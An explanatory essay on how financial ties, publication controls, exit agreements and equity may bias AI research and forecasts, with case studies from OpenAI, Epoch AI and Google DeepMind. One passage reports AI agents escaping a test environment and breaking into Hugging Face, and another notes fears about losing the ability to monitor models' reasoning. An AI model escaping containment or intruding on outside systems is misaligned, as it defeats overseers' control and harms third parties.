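# Financial incentives and motivated reasoning in AI research and forecasting

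## Who pays for AI research and forecasting

Governments, investors, employers and students choosing a career all rely on research and forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work comes from people with a financial tie to the companies that build AI systems. Some work for those companies and own shares in them. Others depend on grants from donors who have invested in the industry, or need a company's permission to use the system they are studying. People in medicine have argued for decades over how far drug companies' money affects what doctors and scientists conclude. The same question now applies to what AI researchers publish and what they come to believe.

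### Who does the work and how they earn a living

Company staff have the largest personal sums at stake. Stock pay at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 staff, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That is more than seven times the level Google reported in 2003, the year before it went public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.7 billion on employees in one quarter, or about $107,000 per worker per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). Shares in a private company are hard to spend until somebody buys them, but staff at the two firms had cashed out about $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). A few very large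 pay packages can raise these averages, so they are a poor guide to what any one researcher earns.

These employees build and test models, and some also study how AI affects the rest of society. Anthropic (2026) set out a research agenda for its Anthropic Institute that covers the economy, security threats and AI's role in AI research. The agenda draws on information from inside the company that outsiders cannot easily get, which makes the work valuable but also hard for them to check.

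University researchers rely mainly on salaries and public grants. Companies fund them too, but estimates of how much depend on what one counts. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the funding acknowledgements in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged industry money, 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit money, and the rest acknowledged no funding. Company ties look more common if one counts authors' affiliations instead. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that more than a third of papers on language AI in 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. Neither method counts shares, consulting fees or a spouse's job.

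A small share of researchers can also hold most of the industry ties. In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in half of the papers but among only 21% of authors. The best-connected 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of industry funding and collaboration.

AI companies often support researchers in kind, by giving them credits to run models on company computers. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 scientific papers and found that those acknowledging such credits relied less often on open models, which anyone can download. The credits may have influenced which models researchers chose, or scientists who already wanted a closed model may have been the ones who applied; the data don't show which. Technology companies also control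 the data needed for research on their products, much of which they fund (*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, 2025).

Some academics also start companies, and a founder's shares can become worth far more than a professor's salary. Such financial interests have caused at least one public dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) alleges that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on AI policy failed to disclose roles at for-profit companies, including vice president at Meta and co-founder of several AI startups that future rules might affect. The complaint is about disclosure and does not establish that the roles changed the article's argument.

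Nonprofits have the most mixed finances. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes widely used data on AI trends, lists its larger sources of income on a public page, *Our Funding*. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it roughly $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI has also worked under contract for Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, and for British and European government bodies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. It says that it looks for full editorial independence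 over publishable work when it chooses partners. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, depends on companies for access to models before release rather than for cash.

Journalists' salaries come from subscriptions, advertising and sometimes philanthropy. Podcasters rely on sponsors and paying listeners. Both groups can depend on AI companies without taking money from them, because an interview with a chief executive attracts an audience and the company decides who gets one.

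### Conflict, bias and lying

A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) required the paper's authors to report research funding, free computing or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. They had to report these ties whether or not they thought the ties had affected their research. This instruction treats having a tie as separate from being biased by it, as does the standard definition of a conflict of interest.

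A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could bias a judgement they are trusted to make. The National Academies, the American advisory body on science and medicine, define it by the risk of undue influence, which exists before anyone has made a bad judgement. Bosten and Kleinberg also stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. For example, a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and reviews its safety tests has a conflict of interest even if the review is scrupulous.

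Motivated reasoning is sincere thinking biased toward a conclusion the thinker wants to be true. An engineer with stock options might check a disappointing test result line by line for flaws, then accept a flattering result from the same test without rechecking it, and believe they were being careful both times.

A selection effect occurs when who gets hired, funded or heard shifts a group's average view, which can happen without any faulty reasoning. If a company mostly attracts applicants who expect very powerful AI within a few years, its staff will forecast early dates on average, even if nobody there has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* makes a similar point about panels of forecasters, whose combined prediction can move simply because different people are answering.

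A person's information environment is the evidence, colleagues, conversations and working assumptions they encounter day to day. An employee who tries unreleased models every week, and eats lunch with people who plan projects around those models, sees different evidence from an economist at a distant university. The employee may well be better informed, but regular conversation with those colleagues can also make a shared guess feel like common knowledge.

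A person can have a conflict of interest, reason in a biased way and work in a one-sided setting without lying, which means asserting what one believes to be false. Showing that somebody lied takes different evidence, such as private messages that contradict a public statement.

These influences are hard to separate in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Staff own equity (shares or options in the company), so motivated reasoning could explain some of the gap. People who already believed in fast progress were also probably more likely to apply for the job. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the same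 research, notes that staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. The staff may also be right. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that they disagree mostly about the future. Most of the staff also expected US unemployment above 12% by 2030, which is an uncomfortable thing to believe about one's own product, although it assumes that the product works extremely well.

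### Why forecasts leave room for bias

Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but someone who predicts in 2023 that machines will match people in 2047 must wait most of a career to find out, and has little to lose in the meantime from being wrong. Shorter-term forecasts help somewhat. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, invited people to predict AI's progress during 2025 and then scored them. The group reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. Accurate benchmark forecasts are some evidence of skill, but they don't test whether forecasters can predict the much longer leap from benchmark scores to machines that can do everything.

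Loose definitions give forecasters even more leeway. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines could outperform human workers at lower cost in every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

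The answers to these two questions are 69 years apart, though they ought to be nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, and wording may not be the whole explanation. They told respondents to assume, when answering the question about tasks, that science would continue without major disruption, while they asked the question about occupations after a series on truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs. A cleaner comparison in the same survey also suggests that wording affects forecasts. The team asked half the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

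People can exploit a spread like that while citing the survey accurately. A company raising money can quote 2047, and an opponent of regulation can quote 2116.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the risks of AI, funded the survey. In *FAQ*, Grace responded to the charge that the results might please these funders. Grace said that money for such surveys had been easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents so that people without strong opinions would take part. This reply addresses deliberate slanting better than unconscious influence. The survey's design is a stronger defence, because the invitation did not mention risk and the team published the answers to both wordings. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar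 disaster as the whole sample, 5%.

Those answers are now three years old, and the corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence had already moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. More recent polls have not produced agreement. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, the median date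 was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Participants in the AI Futures Project survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. They had volunteered for a forecasting exercise run by people known for expecting AGI soon, so selection could explain part of the twenty-year difference, and the definitions could explain more of it. Question wording can cause errors even in professional surveys. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the same panel, found an error caused by asking people to predict what others would conclude, and the institute revised its report.

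Forecasts built on explicit models have a related weakness, because one or two assumptions can decide the answer. Grace and colleagues list earlier models whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The 2052 figure came from comparing the computing power used to train AI with estimates based on biology, and the date beyond 3000 came from a model based on the pace of research insights. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a more recent example, the AI Futures Project's original model. That model used a single kind of measurement, METR's estimates of how long a software task AI can complete, to predict when AI would take over coding at the leading company. Other choices would have been as defensible as that measure, and a forecaster who would like an early or late date can usually find a respectable assumption that produces it.

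### From money to published belief

Money can influence published views in five ways. A company can control publication through contracts or by approving what its staff and partners release. Researchers can have a personal stake in a conclusion because they own shares in a company or hope to work there. Funders choose which people and projects get money, and so decide whose views fill the literature. Honest researchers can form a biased picture when the company that supplies their evidence shares only the favourable findings. Forecasters can take their assumptions about revenue or the speed of progress from companies' pitches to investors.

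The incentives favour different conclusions about AI. A company gains from hype when it is raising capital and from reassurance when a regulator asks about dangers. A nonprofit whose donors fear catastrophe may attract grants more easily with alarming results than with dull ones. A newsletter writer whose subscribers pay to hear that AI is overrated would lose some of them by announcing a change of mind.

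## Control over what gets published

Money influences published opinion most directly when whoever pays for a piece of work decides what its authors may say, or when they may say it. The payer doesn't have to persuade anyone. Companies exercise this control through ordinary contracts and management decisions, most of which also have legitimate uses.

Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality clauses, promising not to reveal facts such as model designs and unreleased test results, since competitors would copy them. Outside partners make similar promises, which can cover even the name of the company paying them. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality clause can still call a company reckless, but can't publish the internal test result that convinced them.

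In review before publication, a manager, lawyer or sponsor reads the finished draft and can ask for cuts, delay it or refuse to release it. Readers rarely learn that a paragraph or a whole paper is missing. Outside evaluators also accept versions of this review. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the safety lab Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Under the agreement, OpenAI kept the right to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding was unfavourable.

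A company that owns the data behind a study can decide who else may inspect that data. The authors may be free to publish their conclusions while nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

Non-disparagement terms go further than confidentiality terms because they ban even criticism based only on public information. They mostly affect former employees, who know the company well and no longer need to please a manager there.

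A dismissed researcher loses access to the evidence, and the dismissal can make remaining colleagues more careful about what they say. Employers also dismiss people for ordinary misconduct, and outsiders often can't tell whether that was the reason.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Such a test is most informative if the companies building the models can't see the answers. A company that has the answers could train a model on them. It could also use the problems to compare many experimental versions of a model and keep whichever scored best. Either practice would make the test a worse guide to the model's general ability.

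Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owned them. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled a new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

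That line left out who owned the problems and who could see the solutions. Epoch AI explained both in January 2025, after people had complained online. For about six weeks, readers did not know who had paid for the benchmark, and for roughly another month they could read about o3's score without knowing that OpenAI had access to the answers.

Many of the mathematicians didn't know either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them and did not name the company. It had also asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of email and shared editing software to prevent leaks. Some contributors were therefore keeping their problems from AI developers without knowing that one developer already had them.

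Epoch AI was free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It could not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agreed in writing, so other researchers could not independently check the benchmark. The planned safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January, so it provided no check on the score announced in December.

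OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to an Epoch AI staff member. Critics replied that outsiders could not verify this promise, and that OpenAI might still be able to use the problems to guide its research without breaking it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at the time that he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

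Epoch AI ran that test in April 2025, on the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and got a score of about 10%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and let it use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger testing setup or a different selection of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers or misreported its result. Still, the public could learn little from the December figure about how the released product would perform, and nobody outside OpenAI could point this out at the time.

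Epoch AI apologised and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors who was paying. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. This policy applied to a further set of harder problems that OpenAI commissioned.

Epoch AI's contract with its sponsor delayed the disclosure of a fact that readers needed to judge how far to trust a score, and the delay covered the weeks when the score got the most attention. Nothing in this history suggests that Epoch AI altered a problem or a score to please the sponsor.

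### Publishing from inside OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, during which he led its policy research team and then served as senior adviser on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but OpenAI's had become too tight for him.

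His other reasons for leaving were that he lacked time for research he thought important, had already given executives much of the advice he had to offer, and wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it was difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with financial conflicts of interest. He could not say which reason mattered most. He also still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, so his departure is only weak evidence that the company was suppressing conclusions it disliked. It is better evidence that a careful review process can become burdensome enough to drive away a senior researcher who agrees there should be one.

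Brundage also expected to be more persuasive outside OpenAI. He believed that AI was improving quickly and that governments needed to act, but people often dismissed such warnings as hype when they came from a company. When a firm controls what its researchers publish, even their honest and accurate statements can therefore be harder to believe.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up the team he had led. The team's economists moved to a group under the company's first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and a year later that group was the subject of a public dispute.

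In December 2025, Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had resigned in September after growing frustrated with limits on what it could publish. According to Wired's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). At least one other economist had left. Other people told Wired anonymously that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to promote good news, like a report that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

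OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had written to staff after Cunningham left that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He wrote that people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was releasing AI as well as studying it.

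Kwon's message is consistent with both sides' accounts. It could mean that researchers who find a problem should help to solve it, or that they should hold back bad news until the company has a solution to announce. Friedlander's reply does not settle the matter either, since a team can publish more papers each year and still shelve the unwelcome ones. The critics' case is also incomplete, because eWeek's account does not identify any study that OpenAI blocked. Outsiders would need drafts, review comments or a list of abandoned projects to tell suppression from an ordinary disagreement about quality or priorities.

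In April 2026 OpenAI published *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they faced automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It argued that AI might be able to do many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, because customers may want a human or because lower prices may increase demand. Many economists with no stake in OpenAI would make the same argument, but it is also a more comfortable message for an AI company than a bare count of the jobs its products could do. The report shows that automation risk is not a forbidden topic at OpenAI, but it came out after the Wired story and reveals little about what happened to earlier drafts.

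Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

Bad news about jobs can also help an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large part of office work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would favour it, which Anthropic disputed. Since a company can gain from alarm as well as reassurance, readers cannot tell from the direction of a finding whether anyone interfered with it.

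### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his website. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many people were probably worth millions of dollars.

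Employers commonly offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise of this kind. OpenAI was instead threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual". Keeping the agreement secret made it more effective. Outsiders who didn't know about the ban on criticism couldn't discount former employees' silence, because they couldn't tell someone who had left with serious worries and signed from someone who had left happy.

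Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. He believed at the time that refusing meant giving up his equity, which he found hard to value but estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. He had not decided what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to keep the option of criticising it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied, so he could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders but could not reveal its secrets to explain why.

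In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it but should have. Vox then published leaked documents. According to Business Insider, one from April 2023 carried Altman's signature and set up the company that handles OpenAI's equity, with terms giving it wide power over former employees' shares. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures cast doubt on Altman's claim that he did not know about the provision, but they do not prove that he had read or remembered those terms, since executives sign many long documents.

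OpenAI reversed course within days of the first report. It said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. It did not release those to whom the company had made the same promise in return.

Altman's point that OpenAI had never carried out the threat is a weaker defence than it may seem, because the company would have had no need to act if everyone stayed quiet. A former employee deciding whether to speak to a reporter had to consider the chance of losing a fortune, and could not know that OpenAI would not act.

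A similar clause became public at Google DeepMind's British offices in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit over Google's military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it banned criticism forever and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. The same day, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned for similar reasons, told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same terms.

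British law overrides any contract term that would stop a worker making a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe the information is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety or another listed failure. A scientist who only thinks Google is moving too fast might not meet that test, and few people would want to risk a court case to find out. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, citing The Washington Post, reports that one employee suspected the clause was unenforceable and so thought its purpose was to intimidate people.

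Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later it said that contracts for new employees no longer restricted what they could criticise after leaving. It also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. The protesting employees want the clause removed from existing contracts, which Google has not done.

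### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Their report showed the public how large the attack was and added to calls for a slowdown in AI development.

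At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. She had also publicly supported a slowdown.

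The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, saying the model was more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear automatically on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of being the leaker. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

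OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had discussed in public. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company as saying that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

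The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He said that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

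Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had received access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

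All three deny leaking anything. Korbak and colleagues add that the article in The Information damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt denies being the source, and METR declined to comment on the firings.

The known facts fit both accounts. Researchers who discussed sensitive matters with outsiders every week would be natural suspects in a leak investigation, but a company that wanted less outside scrutiny might also want to remove them. The dispute depends on what OpenAI had authorised them to share, what they shared, and whether the company treated other staff the same way. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, and some of the messages that might have helped settle the matter were deleted automatically. Korbak defended disappearing messages as standard security practice in Silicon Valley, which they may well be, but their use makes it harder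 for the researchers to prove their account.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi wrote that most people outside OpenAI who commented on the case believed the researchers, and attributed this to the company's record. That record, which includes the exit agreements, is a fair reason to want more than a brief statement, but it cannot show what these three people did. Zvi also accepted that OpenAI could have good reasons that it cannot easily make public.

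Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and the colleagues are anonymous. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure that they are following it. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would help whichever account is true.

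They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Zvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

### Silence without a change of belief

People who can't publish a view can still hold it. Kokotajlo's opinion of OpenAI did not depend on whether he signed the exit agreement, and Liguori objected to Google's military work while contractually barred from criticising the company. Control over publication can therefore explain missing papers, late disclosures and quiet former employees, but it does much less to explain why someone inside a company would sincerely expect AI to transform the world by 2030 and say so privately to friends.

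The control is also incomplete. Zvi records that, while still at OpenAI, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of a petition to slow the most advanced AI research. Since colleagues have expressed gloomier views under their own names, pressure from the legal department can't explain every optimistic statement from current staff. Equity could still affect how those staff judge the evidence.

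Formal restrictions usually leave documents, which helps anyone investigating them. The FrontierMath paper first mentioned OpenAI in its fifth online version, so anyone could date the disclosure. Vox obtained OpenAI's exit papers and The Washington Post read a Google DeepMind contract, so reporters could establish the terms without guessing at anyone's motives.

Informal pressure is much harder to document. If a manager says in a meeting that a paper is "not a priority", or an economist drops a project because getting it approved would be a nuisance, there may be no record. This is why the evidence in the dispute over OpenAI's economists consists largely of a farewell message and anonymous interviews.

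The public cases are also a biased sample, because most surfaced when somebody left and was willing to take a risk. OpenAI is involved in nearly all of them, which may be because it restricts its staff more than other companies do, or because more of its former employees talk and more reporters call them. Google's clause was in at least one contract from 2024 and attracted no public attention until two people resigned in 2026, so a company may have no known dispute only because its employees left without speaking publicly.

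## Equity and personal judgement

Owning part of an AI company might make an employee more optimistic about it, whereas confidentiality clauses and exit agreements can only keep them quiet. Someone whose savings depend on the share price has a reason to hope that the company's models are safe and that demand for them will keep growing, and that hope can influence their judgement without their noticing. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence in the laboratory, though with far smaller sums than AI companies pay.

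### How a stake can bend a sincere judgement

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what suits them only if they have reasons they think would persuade a neutral observer. But wanting a particular conclusion affects which memories they search and which standards they apply to the evidence, so they can build a one-sided case and still feel objective.

A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may have to check whether its new model helps people write malicious software. The shares could affect which question the researcher asks. "Does the model help experts more than a search engine does?" will probably get a more reassuring answer than "Can a beginner now do this?" The shares could also affect how much evidence seems enough. The researcher might consider three successful attacks too few to report, but three failed ones enough to end the investigation.

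Choosing when to stop testing can greatly affect a researcher's conclusion, even when every test is fair. Suppose a dangerous model passes a noisy safety test 20% of the time. A researcher who repeats the test after each failure, up to four attempts in all, and stops at the first pass will wrongly clear the model 59% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test. Rerunning a test after a surprising result is often good practice, so the researcher could do this without feeling dishonest.

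The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs as things that people value and protect, much like possessions. A pleasant belief makes its owner feel better or work harder, but it also leads to bad decisions. A driver who wrongly believes that the brakes work will soon suffer for the mistake. Long-range forecasters rarely face such prompt correction, and one person's opinion hardly changes the chance that a danger arrives, so on this account wishful thinking should be common among them. The same logic applies to a campaigner whose reputation depends on the danger being real.

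Like safety staff, auditors are paid by the company they are supposed to check. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Experiments on taking sides

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of studies in which people argued over a lawsuit. One person played a plaintiff who wanted $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and another played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports. Before bargaining, they wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

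The researchers assigned sides at random, but plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Plaintiffs also thought a fair settlement would be higher than defendants did. The researchers attributed the bias to each side giving more weight to the information that helped it. Pairs who disagreed more about the judge's award were less likely to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

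In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tested a way to reduce the bias, using 98 business students in 49 pairs. In the 26 pairs who bargained as usual, the plaintiff's guess at the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, a large gap given that the actual award was $30,560. In the other 23 pairs, each person first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the others. These pairs also read that disputants often overlook such weaknesses, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In an earlier study, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

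*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) addresses a possible objection, that people in these studies were still preparing to argue, by separating what people say for a client from what they believe. In one experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, under instructions to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that.

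Even at this point, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who had only been exaggerating for their clients should have stopped by then. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were.

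The researchers had expected money to make the bias worse. They paid some agents a flat $9 and gave others a $3 base plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the sale price favoured their client. A third group got $3 plus whatever "future business" the client chose to award, up to $10. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers paid everyone a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. This familiarity made no significant difference either, so being on a client's side was enough to produce the bias.

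Moore and colleagues suggest that money may change beliefs less than other pressures do because it gives people an obvious excuse for exaggerating. An agent who exaggerates for cash can privately admit it, while one who exaggerates out of loyalty may resolve the discomfort by coming to believe the exaggeration. This may be relevant to AI companies, where many people say they joined for the mission. However, the experiment is poor evidence that shares are harmless, because the payments were tiny and the 56 agents were split between two sides and three pay schemes, leaving about nine in each group.

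The same paper reports an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company being audited had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and the auditors' pay didn't depend on their answers.

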